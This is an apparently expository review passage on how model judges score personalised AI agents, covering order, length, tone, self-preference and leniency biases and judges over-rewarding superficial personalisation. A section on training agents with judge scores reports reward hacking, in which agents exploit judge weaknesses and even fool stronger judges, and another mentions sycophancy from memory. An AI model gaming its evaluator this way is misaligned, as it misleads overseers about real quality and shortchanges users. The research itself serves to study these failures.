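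AuPEL offers some evidence to the contrary. Wang and colleagues compared four sizes of one text generator, all given the same user histories, and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. The largest version scored 325 points higher than the smallest for quality, 264 higher for personalisation and 206 higher for relevance. If PARPO were simply a stronger writer, one might expect its gains to follow the same order, with readability, like quality here, rising most.

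But the smallest generator had only 220 million parameters, and its prose had plenty of room to improve. The systems in the 20-task study may already have been close to the top of the readability scale, which would produce a ceiling effect. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, and a rival averages 4.8 for readability and 3.5 for user relevance. An agent that deserves 0.6 more on both can gain only 0.2 on readability but the full 0.6 on user relevance. Averages this high do occur. MAPLE scored 5 on 88% of its answers and averaged 4.78, so even a perfect successor could beat it by only 0.22.

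The inference about PARPO could still be correct, and researchers could support it in several ways. One is to estimate how much general quality affects each measure, by having raters score generic answers that vary in quality but fit the user equally well. Suppose a one-unit improvement in general quality raised user relevance by 0.9, question relevance by 0.6 and readability by 0.4, and PARPO raised them by 0.80, 0.30 and 0.20. The last two gains each imply a half-unit improvement in general quality, which would account for 0.45 of the gain in user relevance. The remaining 0.35 would be evidence of better fit to the user, provided that no measure had hit its ceiling.

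A second option is to run PARPO twice on each task, once with the right profile and once with another user's, much as Wang and colleagues did with past writing. The agent's general abilities would be the same in both runs, so a drop in user relevance would come from the profile and show that PARPO uses what it knows about the user. To show that it does so better than SkillRL, the researchers would have to run SkillRL the same way and compare the drops.

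The option that needs the least new work is to have raters score the 80 existing answers again, this time beside the wrong profile. If PARPO's lead on user relevance shrank from 0.80 to 0.45, then 0.35 of that lead would depend on who the user was. This would still not isolate useful tailoring, because an answer that names the user's hobbies would lose marks beside the wrong profile even if it was personalised in no other way.

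## Which general biases do model judges bring?

A model judge's score for user relevance can change for reasons unrelated to the user, such as which answer the judge reads first. Model judges became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a test by Zheng and colleagues that compares judges' choices with those of people. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recounts that this early work found high agreement between models and humans, but also that the judges tended to favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own text.

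### Order of presentation

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) cites two possible reasons why an answer's position in the prompt affects how a model judges it. Language models make best use of information at the beginning and end of a long text, and the mechanism that relates words to one another tends to give more weight to earlier text. Judges most often favour the first answer, but some favour the last.

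To measure order bias, researchers show a judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored order would choose the first answer half the time, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measure the bias by how far this share is from one half. They tested 21 judges in March and April 2026. For each judge in the 20-task study, the table shows the MT-Bench result of the closest match among these 21, with built-in reasoning turned off.

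| Judge in the 20-task study | Model tested | Order bias | Correlation between length and verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 0.0018 |
| GLM-5.1 | GLM-5 | 0.052 | 0.0024 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 0.0007 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 | 0.0044 |

For GPT-5.4, one of the two positions won about 58% of the time. Across all 21 judges, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier models were generally less biased than small ones, but newer models were not always less biased than older ones. GPT-4o, which is two years older than GPT-5.4, had a bias of only 0.045.

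The order of the answers tends to affect verdicts more when the choice is hard. When Norman and colleagues swapped the answers, GLM-5 changed 9.6% of its verdicts on MT-Bench and 22.7% on JudgeBench, a harder test, though Gemini 3.1 Pro changed a smaller share on JudgeBench. In the study of summaries, where judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order reversed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's choices and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the bias is strongest when two answers are close in quality.

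A judge's bias on one test may not carry over to another. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which also used summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same position in both orders 795 times, and 794 of those choices were for the second. On MT-Bench, its order bias was only 0.041. GPT-4o-mini also leaned towards the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions.

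PARPO and SkillRL had similar scores on ETAPP, so the order of their answers could easily decide a comparison between them. Zhang, Li and colleagues don't report whether the model judges in the 20-task study saw the four answers together or one at a time. Order might explain part of PARPO's lead if each judge saw the answers together and PARPO's always came first, but this bias could not arise if each judge saw one answer at a time.

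### Length

A judge has a length bias if it prefers longer answers for their length itself, rather than for the extra useful material they often contain. Norman and colleagues found almost no sign of this bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, and they conclude that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially since 2023. They warn that they used only one set of instructions.

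Another 2026 study, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues), used newer judges and found a strong link between an answer's length and its rank. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and the same models then ranked all eight answers to each question. Doubling an answer's length went with a rank 1.31 places better, after the researchers accounted for the model that wrote it and its position in the list. However, completeness was one of the judges' five criteria, which gives longer answers a legitimate advantage.

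Changing an answer's length without changing its meaning gives a cleaner test of length bias. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, used a model to shorten and lengthen passages, then had four small open models judge how relevant each version was to a search query. Shortening consistently lowered the scores. Lengthening raised the scores of poor passages but sometimes lowered those of good ones, so padding seems to help weak answers most.

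People like length too. *Polyrating* (2024) estimated that it gained a model 41 rating points with human judges and 48 with model judges.

In a personalisation score, a bias towards longer answers would favour an agent that explains at length why each suggestion suits the user. It would distort scores most when the user's profile includes "prefers short answers", because an agent that followed this preference could score lower than one that ignored it.

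### Formatting and tone

A neat layout or a confident tone can make an answer look better than it is. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that checks whether answers are "well-organized". An agent that opens every answer with a bulleted summary will pass, whatever the content.

Human raters and model judges sometimes score the same style differently. *Polyrating* found that more readable text gained 11 points with people but lost 4 with model judges, while repetition lost 4 points with people but gained 9 with model judges. The judges date from 2024 or earlier. If newer ones have the same biases, they could give high readability scores to dense prose that a person would find tiring.

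The evidence for a bias towards a confident tone is less direct. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites earlier work in which both people and models showed authority bias, a tendency to trust text that seems authoritative. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise among the habits that agents pick up when trained on judges' scores.

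Personalisation also changes an answer's tone. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* compared answers from nine models with and without a description of the user. With the description, the models generally hedged more and offered more emotional validation. Spohn and colleagues found that a warm tone alone can raise a judge's personalisation score, so an agent with a user's profile may score higher because its answers are warmer, even if its recommendations are no better. Some users want warmth, but a judge that rewards it for everyone is not measuring how well an answer suits the particular user.

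### Preference for a judge's own or related text

A judge may put its own answers first because it is biased or because they are the best. Ansari and colleagues separate the two by keeping the answer fixed and changing the judge:

bias = (average rank from the other seven judges) − (rank from the model that wrote the answer).

Rank 1 is best. If the other judges place an answer fifth on average and its own model places it second, the bias is 3. The judges didn't know which model had written each answer, yet all eight favoured their own, by 1.22 places on average. The bias was 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.97 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B. These are recent models, so the bias has not disappeared.

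Simpler measures of self-preference can be misleading. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also thought its answers were the best. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale than the other judges did, presumably because it was strict with everyone, yet it ranked them 2.22 places higher than the other judges did.

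Judges also favour answers from related models. Awuni and colleagues tested four families of older open models, and no judge saw its own answers. Each family's answers got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from the related judge than from the other judges. This comparison holds the answers fixed, and it showed a bias of 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. Comparing each judge's support for its own family with its support for other families would have shown a bias of 16 points for Qwen and none for Yi, because Qwen wrote better answers.

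Having several judges score the same fixed answer can show that they disagree, but not which of them is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures only how much more often a judge picks its own inferior answer than a similarly poor one from another model. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with separate "gold" judgments of quality. Awuni and colleagues added human verdicts to their statistical model, and the family effect hardly changed. The doctors' review of the medical answers is still incomplete.

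Familiarity may explain much of the effect. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each answer was to each judge, using the probability the judge assigned to each next word or part of a word. Text from a related model was about twice as probable per word as other text. Accounting for predictability reduced the family effect by 61%, although the researchers caution that this doesn't prove familiarity causes it.

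Anonymising answers does so little because their phrasing, structure or reasoning can still be familiar to the judge. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the models' names on 200 questions, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the style would mean rewriting every answer in the same voice. That could remove some of what the judge is supposed to score, because a personalised agent adapts its tone and length to its user.

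In the 20-task study, this bias would probably have worked against PARPO. PARPO and SkillRL are built on Qwen models, and none of the four judges belongs to that family. GPT-5.4 was the only judge from the same developer as one of the systems being compared. It might have favoured GPT-4o, but it still put PARPO first.

### Generous scoring

Leniency is a tendency to give higher scores than an answer deserves. *Judging the Judges* (2024) measured it with a simple model in which a judge gives the correct verdict with probability P꜀ and otherwise accepts the answer with probability P₊. A P₊ above 0.5 indicates leniency. P₊ was 0.99 for Llama2-70B and 0.87 for Mistral-7B, but only 0.19 for JudgeLM-7B.

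The small judges tested by Yu and colleagues scored passages from 0 to 3, giving a higher score than the human assessor in 45% to 67% of cases and a lower one in 5% to 12%. They rarely gave an irrelevant passage the top score, but often rated it somewhat relevant. This fits another bias that *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* describes, in which judges avoid both ends of a scale.

Stronger judges seem to be less lenient. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) asked models whether answers met specific criteria and compared their verdicts with the majority verdict of three frontier models. On science questions, GPT-4o-mini wrongly accepted 19.8% of the criteria and wrongly rejected 4.4%. GPT-5's errors were fewer and more balanced, at 4.1% and 2.9%.

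If a judge adds half a point to every answer, the ranking doesn't change. Leniency does more harm when it mostly raises the scores of weak answers. If a generic answer deserves 2 for user relevance and a well-tailored one deserves 5, a judge that gives them 3 and 5 shrinks the advantage of tailoring from three points to two. Strictness can also vary with the role a judge is given in its instructions, such as checking evidence. Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) found such shifts in *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, although large models still ranked search systems in much the same order. An average of 4.2 may therefore mean different things in different studies.

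### What the usual remedies leave behind

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends judging every pair in both orders and declaring a tie, or asking a person, when the verdict changes. This stops a judge from favouring an answer for its position, but declaring ties can discard a lot of information, including any real preference the judge had. In the panel of older models that Awuni and colleagues studied, 55.4% of verdicts reversed. Random indecision can't explain this rate, because a judge that picks one answer with probability p regardless of order gives two different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. Two competent answers that differ only in how well they suit the user are especially likely to end up as a tie.

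The judge's confidence doesn't help identify unreliable verdicts. In about 75% of the contradictory pairs that Yu and colleagues found, the judge assigned its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders.

To counter length bias, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests telling the judge to penalise unnecessary words, or cutting the longer answer to 120% of the shorter one's length. Cutting could remove the part that suits the user, such as a vegan option at the end of a list. Penalising length is also wrong for someone who wants detail. A better rule would take the preferred length from the user profile, if it includes one.

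Using judges from several developers reduces the effect of any one model's preference for its own text. With eight judges, a bias of 1.22 places in one of them moves an answer's average rank by only 0.15 places. However, Awuni and colleagues found that, compared with a balanced panel, changing the mix of model families altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes. A panel also cannot remove a bias that all its members share, such as a preference for long answers.

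Repeated runs average out random variation but not consistent bias. Qwen 3 8B had the worst order bias of the 21 judges, yet its agreement with itself across repeated runs was 0.992 out of 1. A detailed scoring guide doesn't remove self-preference either. Ansari and colleagues found a bias of 1.22 places with their five criteria and 1.26 without them.

### Training an agent on judge scores

A model judge's biases affect the scores it gives an agent. If developers also train the agent on those scores, the biases can change the agent's answers, because training reinforces any phrase the judge scores too highly. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent's score keeps rising because the agent exploits the judge's mistakes.

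Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions, using GPT-4o-mini to check its answers against lists of criteria. Every 20 steps, they tested it on separate questions with both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. A fixed difference in strictness between the judges would not explain why one score fell while the other rose.

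A stronger training judge reduces the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to check the criteria that an agent had newly satisfied according to its training judge. On medical questions, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

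Even when the model was trained with the stronger judge, the judges comparing it with the original preferred it only if they had the list of criteria. Without the list, they preferred the original on 78.4% of prompts, according to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. An agent that learns to satisfy key points about a user could likewise score higher without suiting the user any better.

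A second judge doesn't always catch an agent that exploits the judge it was trained on. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that agents exploited small judges less severely when the judges reasoned before scoring, but a stronger judge's scores for the agents' answers still fell as training went on. *Checking the Checkers* describes a case where the trained agent's answers also fooled the stronger judge, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative writing test. Agreement between the training judge and another judge can therefore mean they share a weakness.

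PARPO's training makes this possible. Its reward combined scores from a model judge with scores from a learned model of users' preferences. Zhang, Li and colleagues do not name the training judge. The reward dimensions they list are personalisation, proactivity and procedure, which are also the dimensions on which ETAPP scores the finished agent. Removing the learned preference model lowered the personalisation score by 0.23 points, while removing the whole personal reward lowered it by 0.48. About half the benefit of the personal reward therefore remained without the preference model, and presumably came from the judge.

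Some of PARPO's lead on ETAPP may thus reflect what model judges score highly rather than what suits users. The same could be true of its lead with the four judges in the 20-task study. Those judges came from four different developers, so one model's quirks are unlikely to explain the lead, but the judges may share broader biases. SkillRL complicates this explanation because it also received ETAPP's personalisation reward. It should have learned some of the same habits, although PARPO may have learned them more thoroughly.

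The best evidence against reward hacking is that the 15 human experts also ranked PARPO first. People don't share all of a model's biases, so an agent that had only learned to score well with a model judge should lose some of its advantage when people rate it. The experts' ranking is especially useful because the main experiments by Yang and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues used stronger models as the reference. Still, people also tend to favour longer responses, and some of the features that raise model judges' scores could also impress them.

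The size of PARPO's lead over SkillRL would be more informative than the ranking. The developers could have the training judge score the same 80 answers, put all the scores on a common scale, and compare the lead under that judge with the leads under the four other judges and the experts. If the lead were largest with the training judge and smallest with the experts, part of it would probably be due to judges' preferences. If the lead were similar with all of them, that would suggest that people could also see most of the improvement.

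## Do model judges reward the appearance of personalisation?

Several model judges give extra credit to answers that look personal but don't suit the user any better, such as those that open with the user's hobby or work in every detail of their profile. Much of the evidence comes from the June 2026 study by Zhang, Liu and August, which compared models with human raters at three stages of personalisation: working out a user's attributes from past conversations, choosing the attributes that matter to a new request, and using them in an answer.

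The study used 550 conversations from 50 real users. The main source was WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers treated all conversations from one internet address as one person's, which is only approximately right. They removed accounts that looked like scripts and people who had barely used the chatbot.

### Attributes from real conversations

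A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, read the conversations and listed attributes of each user. Three paid raters then marked each of 1,983 attributes as accepted, uncertain or rejected. The attributes belonged to 77 users, 47 real and 30 from three synthetic datasets. The raters found problems with an additional 22% of attributes when the conversations were real.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to sort the 1,225 attributes that raters had doubted or rejected. Just over half were overgeneralisations, such as "is learning French", which was based on one translation request. Another 20% lacked visible evidence. In 16%, the model had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, when one user asked for help with a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that they had five years of marketing experience.

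Nothing in this profile would show a model judge that it might be wrong, so the judge would probably give a high score to an answer written for a marketing professional, even if the real user knows nothing about marketing. This problem could not arise in the 20-task study because its users are fictional and their profiles are true by definition, whereas an assistant for real people usually has to build the profile itself.

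Revision can fix many of these errors. Zhang, Liu and August trained a small classifier on the human labels and had the model revise the attributes that the classifier flagged. In a trial with 250 attributes, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

### Which attributes matter to a request

For the second stage, the researchers paired the real users' attributes with 41 requests from a collection of human-written prompts. Three people and five models then decided whether the attribute should affect the answer for 3,973 pairs. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three with downloadable weights (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B).

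Each person considered about 20% of the attributes relevant, while the models chose 40% to 60%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, averaged 0.43 among the humans and 0.60 among the models, but was only 0.30 between humans and models. The models therefore share a standard that is more generous than the one people use.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the human majority, by a small margin. It picked 84% of the attributes that people had chosen, but only 37% of its picks were among them. At these rates, if people marked 20 out of 100 attributes as relevant, Claude would mark about 45, including 17 of the 20.

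In one example, a user asks about the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory, and the attribute is that the user is creative. Qwen3-4B, a small model, labelled this attribute relevant because the answer could refer to creative processes. After it was trained on the human labels, its explanation was that a basic definition should stay the same whoever asks. Training raised the share of its choices that people agreed with from 27% to 61%. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, Language Interaction Lab's blog post about the study, describes a similar case in which a chatbot suggests a computer-themed holiday to someone who once mentioned being a software developer.

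The wording of the task may explain part of the gap. The instructions were to answer yes if the attribute would change the answer in any way, including its tone or choice of examples. Read literally, that makes the models' yes answers defensible, since a creative person might enjoy a more imaginative example. The human raters seem to have considered whether the change would be worth making.

Two details of the set-up also affect the figures. According to a caption in the appendix, the annotation screen displayed the models' votes for reference. If the raters saw these votes, their own ratings probably moved closer to the models', and the true gap is larger. The researchers filtered out combinations of user and request with fewer than two potentially relevant attributes. With random combinations, people would presumably have found even fewer than 20% relevant.

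A model that rates half the profile as relevant may be poor at judging when an answer should leave out personal details. It could mark down a plain definition of a musical mode for ignoring the user's creativity, and give a higher score to an answer that includes details a person would omit.

### Irrelevant details in answers

Agents have the same tendency when they write. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a set of tests for personalised assistants, warns against a hotel recommendation that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. *BenchPreS* (2026) tested whether models leave out stored preferences that don't fit the situation, and found they applied them in up to 86% of cases.

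These failures can occur even when the model understands the preference. *PairPref* (2026) keeps the preference and the request the same but changes the situation, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. Eight models applied the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs for which they wrote answers. These models would score well on an evaluation that included only situations where the preference applies.

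*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) divides excessive personalisation into irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy). Adding systems for remembering users lowered the scores of the six models tested by 26% to 61%. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a model without memories cannot bring up an irrelevant one. But memory also made the models worse at correcting users' factual errors. GPT-4o-mini scored 81 out of 100 on this without memory and 39 with a simple system that looked up past conversations.

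*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, the January 2026 study with the moody cat example, separates deciding how to use a preference from writing the answer. Its researchers labelled each preference as one to ignore, one that may support the answer, or one that must dominate it. For example, an assistant should ignore a taste for strong rhythms when the user asks for audio to fall asleep to. The table shows how often people and models chose the correct label when they saw one preference at a time.

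| Rater | Preference to ignore | Preference that must dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 86% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 82% |

Even with explicit instructions to consider whether the preference applied, the models failed to identify most of the irrelevant preferences, though they recognised most of the relevant ones. GPT-5 was worse than the older GPT-4.1 at ignoring irrelevant preferences, so greater general ability does not seem to solve the problem.

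While building the test, the researchers noticed that human annotators, like models, often assume a preference must be used once they see it next to a request, which makes their judgments too favourable. The 15 experts in the 20-task study could have made the same assumption if they read the user profiles.

### Were the personalised answers better?

In the third stage of the study by Zhang, Liu and August, the five models wrote answers with and without the user's attributes. The personalised answers used only attributes that most of the human raters had called relevant, so the models could not weaken them by choosing the wrong ones. The three human raters and the same five models then compared each personalised answer with a generic one. They gave a separate rating for each attribute, from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one), with 3 as neutral.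 The raters weren't told which answer was which, although a mention of the user's hobby would have revealed the personalised one.

People rated 54.6% of the personalised answers at 3 or below, meaning no better than the generic ones. This figure includes ties, so it doesn't show that most of the personalised answers were worse. The average human rating was slightly above neutral, and every model judge was more enthusiastic:

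| Rater | Average rating | Correlation with the human average |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 3.18 | |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |

Llama's scores had the highest correlation with human ratings, but Llama also overrated personalisation the most. This is possible because a correlation doesn't change when a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount. Compared with the other judges, Llama was fairly good at telling the better personalised answers from the worse ones, but it greatly exaggerated their advantage over generic answers. According to the paper's main text, the commercial models had the strongest correlations, which doesn't match these figures from its appendix.

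Even the best correlation looks poor, but the human raters didn't agree closely with one another either. The average correlation between two of them was 0.325. From this figure, one can estimate how a fourth rater of the same kind would have done. If r is the correlation between any two raters, the expected correlation between a new rater and the average of three others is

3r / √(3 + 6r),

which comes to about 0.44. Llama's 0.38 is not far below that. So the best model judges may be nearly as good as one more stranger at ranking these answers, and the low correlations partly reflect how hard the task is for anyone other than the user.

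The model judges' high scores are a separate problem, and the difficulty of the task doesn't explain them. Random disagreement would put some judges above the human average and others below it, but all five were above. A developer relying on Llama's average of 4.02 would conclude that personalisation clearly helped, while the human average of 3.18 suggests that it hardly mattered.

Training on human ratings did not produce a better judge. Several small models trained to predict the ratings reached correlations of only about 0.3. Human labels had brought large improvements at the first two stages, where the questions were narrower.

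### "Given your interest in machine learning"

Zhang, Liu and August suspected that judges were rewarding answers for mentioning an attribute of the user. An answer that begins "Given your interest in machine learning" sounds personal even if the rest would be the same for anybody. They used GPT-5.4 to identify answers that explicitly mentioned a relevant attribute, and compared each judge's average rating for these answers with its average for the others.

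Model judges can overrate or underrate visible personalisation. Several of the judges with downloadable weights rated explicit mentions higher, while people's ratings differed by only 0.03 points on the five-point scale. GPT-5.4 rated explicit mentions 0.07 points lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated them 0.39 points lower, the only significant penalty among the judges.

Other differences between the answers could explain the result. Claude named an attribute in only 5% of its answers, so the answers with and without mentions came largely from different models and may also have differed in length, tone or accuracy. Researchers could isolate the effect of a mention by comparing answers that are identical except for one sentence naming an attribute.

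Models that named attributes more often in their own answers also tended to reward other answers more for doing so, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This would be a problem for developers who use the same model to write and to judge, because the judge would reward the writer's habit of naming attributes.

However, the correlation is based on only five models. A value of 0.90 means the two rankings matched except for one swapped pair of neighbours. Five of the 120 possible orderings (about 4%) would match at least this well. Counting equally strong negative correlations doubles the figure to 8%. The pattern is plausible but needs testing with more models.

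In the 20-task study, PARPO's answer about the shopping cart linked its suggestions to Jordan's work and home, which could have helped it with a judge that favours explicit mentions of the user's attributes. GPT-5.4, the only model that judged in both studies, showed almost no such preference, and neither did the human raters. Explicit mentions are therefore unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 and the 15 experts put PARPO first. The experiment did not include the other three judges, Gemini-3.1-Pro, Kimi-K2.6 and GLM-5.1.

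### Personalisation scores without a user

The May 2026 experiment by Spohn and colleagues in *APM* gives cleaner evidence, because the models that wrote the answers had no information about any user. Even so, the smaller model's personalisation scores were 16% to 30% lower than the larger model's, depending on what information the judge had about the supposed user.

Pretending to know the user raised scores most when the judge had no profile of the user. Giving the judge a profile reduced the effect, but how much depended on the type of profile. With a short list of randomly drawn attributes, the pretence raised the score by only about 12%. With a fuller description of a fictional person, it more than doubled the score, from 0.81 to 1.78, and a warm tone raised it by 36%. The judge gave all the answers low scores when it had the fuller description, so it did detect that they had little to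 do with the person, but it still scored answers higher when they pretended to know the person.

Spohn and colleagues propose replacing the single personalisation score with narrower questions. Their judge rates an answer on ten principles of style, such as how elaborate, casual or persuasive it is. It doesn't decide whether the user would like these qualities. A separate list of preferences determines that, and the reward for an answer y is

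r = Σⱼ pⱼ Jⱼ(y),

where Jⱼ(y) is the judge's rating on principle j, and pⱼ is positive if the user likes that quality and negative if the user dislikes it.

The benchmark uses simulated users, and a random rule links each user's way of writing to what the user prefers. Users who write enthusiastically might want persuasive answers in one run and the opposite in another. The agent has to learn the rule from feedback on other users, so it can't rely on stereotypes.

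The random rule also cancels the judge's biases. Suppose the judge rates every answer 2 points too high for being elaborate. This adds 2 to the reward for a user with p = 1 and subtracts 2 for a user with p = −1. Since both kinds of user are equally likely, the error averages to zero. Spohn and colleagues prove that any agent that ignores the user has an expected reward of zero, whatever the judge's biases, as long as the preferences average zero and don't depend on the answer.

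On a version of this score, the four sets of answers written without user data all landed between 5.40 and 5.52, close to the midpoint of 5.5. This confirms that the biases cancel, but it doesn't show that the judge rates style accurately. The method reversed half of the ratings at random, so any set of answers would have ended up near the midpoint.

A better sign is that the score rises when an agent has more information about the user. In the best method, a classifier used the user's earlier messages to select a style instruction for the model. The model's answers beat unpersonalised ones 1.52 times for every loss when the classifier had one earlier conversation, and 2.21 times when it had four.

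The cancellation works only because the benchmark uses invented preferences that are evenly balanced, and real preferences aren't. If most people like elaborate answers, a judge that overrates elaborateness will still favour an agent that writes elaborately for everyone. The ten principles also cover only style, so they can't be used to judge whether a restaurant or a pair of shoes suits someone. But the same division of labour could work with real users. They could state how elaborate they want an answer to be, and the judge would rate only how elaborate it is.

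### Judges with defined errors to look for

The January study of irrelevant preferences also gave its judge a narrower task. GPT-4.1 rated the severity of five errors from 0 to 5:

- The answer is confined to the user's preference when general suggestions would also be appropriate.
- It mixes general and preference-based suggestions when the user wants only one kind.
- It ignores a preference that matters.
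- It makes impractical suggestions, such as energetic music for falling asleep.
- It repeats itself, for example by restating the user's preferences.

Two human annotators rated answers with the same guidelines, and the judge's scores matched theirs closely. The weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.87. This agreement is far higher than any in the study by Zhang, Liu and August, but it is based on only two annotators.

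However, the judge's input included the correct label for how the answer should use each preference. The close agreement therefore shows that a model can spot a misused preference once someone has decided which preferences apply. Making that decision is harder, as GPT-4.1 had recognised only 28% of the preferences that should be ignored when it wasn't given the label.

In *PersEvalBench*, Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026) tested judges without this help. They wrote 403 scenarios in which a user's past conversations do or don't bear on a new request. In one, the user first insists on online-only options but later prefers a mix of online and in-person. They gave each scenario a good answer and a flawed one, and made the two as similar as possible in accuracy, completeness and style. The judge reads the conversations and one answer, and decides whether the answer uses the user's information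 properly, too little or too much.

| Judge | Overuse recognised | Neglect recognised | Good answers wrongly faulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.5% | 52.3% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5 | 75.5% | 54.6% | 12.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 65.6% | 58.5% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.7% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, earlier versions of two of the judges in the 20-task study, identified most cases of excessive personalisation when asked directly. This counts against the idea that model judges simply favour responses that use as much of the profile as possible. They may reward an irrelevant detail in an overall score but still identify it as irrelevant when asked about it.

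But the judges often misdiagnosed failures, labelling 26.6% of the answers that neglected a user's preference as overusing one. On the scenarios that people also judged, people recognised 94.4% of the cases of neglect, and the best model judge recognised 63.9%. Highlighting the relevant parts of the conversation helped only slightly, so finding the information was not the judges' main difficulty.

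A model judge can also agree closely with people without a list of errors. In *Behaviorally Grounded User Profiles from the Wild for Personalized Alignment* (2026), nine computer science students compared pairs of answers and chose the one that was more personalised and useful. They made 419 judgments, and a model judge agreed with their majority vote in 90% of cases. Some answers came from models before special training and others from models after it, so the differences may have been easy to see. The judgments were also partly about how personalised an answer was, and people and models can agree on that but disagree about whether the personalisation was welcome.

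### Would the users themselves disagree with the judges?

The human raters in the study by Zhang, Liu and August were rating answers meant for strangers. They might have undervalued a reference that the real user would have appreciated, in which case the model judges' higher scores could have been more accurate.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) tested this with 87 people who judged answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. For each query, the same model wrote one answer with access to the person's memories and one without. The researchers varied how strongly the instructions encouraged the model to use the memories.

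| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories wherever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The users liked personalised answers no more than the third-party raters had, and they liked the most heavily personalised ones least. Automatic judges that could read the same memories chose the personalised answer much more often than the users did, so the gap between judges and humans wasn't just because the earlier raters were strangers to the users. A model judge correctly predicted 59.6% of the users' clear preferences, compared with 72.8% for a model trained on such preferences.

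Personalisation did help with some models. With the middle instruction, users preferred Claude Opus 5's personalised answers by 48.1% to 36.5% but preferred Gemini 3.1 Pro's generic answers by 59.5% to 30.7%. The researchers chose pairs in which the memories made a substantial difference, so the results may not hold for answers that use memories more lightly.

Pooling the ratings can also make opposite reactions cancel out. Zhang, Liu and August used a majority vote for relevance and averages for answer quality. If naming a hobby raises one person's rating by a point and lowers another's by a point, the average effect is zero, and it looks as if nobody cares. The finding that people barely react to explicit mentions could hide strong reactions of this kind, and three raters are too few to tell. The researchers acknowledge the problem, and the Language Interaction Lab post adds that averaging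 people into a single human standard removes the differences between people that personalisation is meant to serve.

Even a judge that matched the average rater perfectly would not reward or penalise "Given your interest in machine learning" for any user. Without information about how each user feels, it would be wrong both for those who enjoy being recognised and for those who find it intrusive.

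## How closely do raters agree, and what does agreement show?

Evaluators who can't ask the target user often treat agreement between raters as evidence that a score is sound. But agreement between the same two raters can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of answers to which two raters give the same score. It can be high even when the raters disagree about the answers that matter most. Suppose two raters read 100 answers and decide whether each one suits the user:

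| | Rater B: suits | Rater B: doesn't suit |
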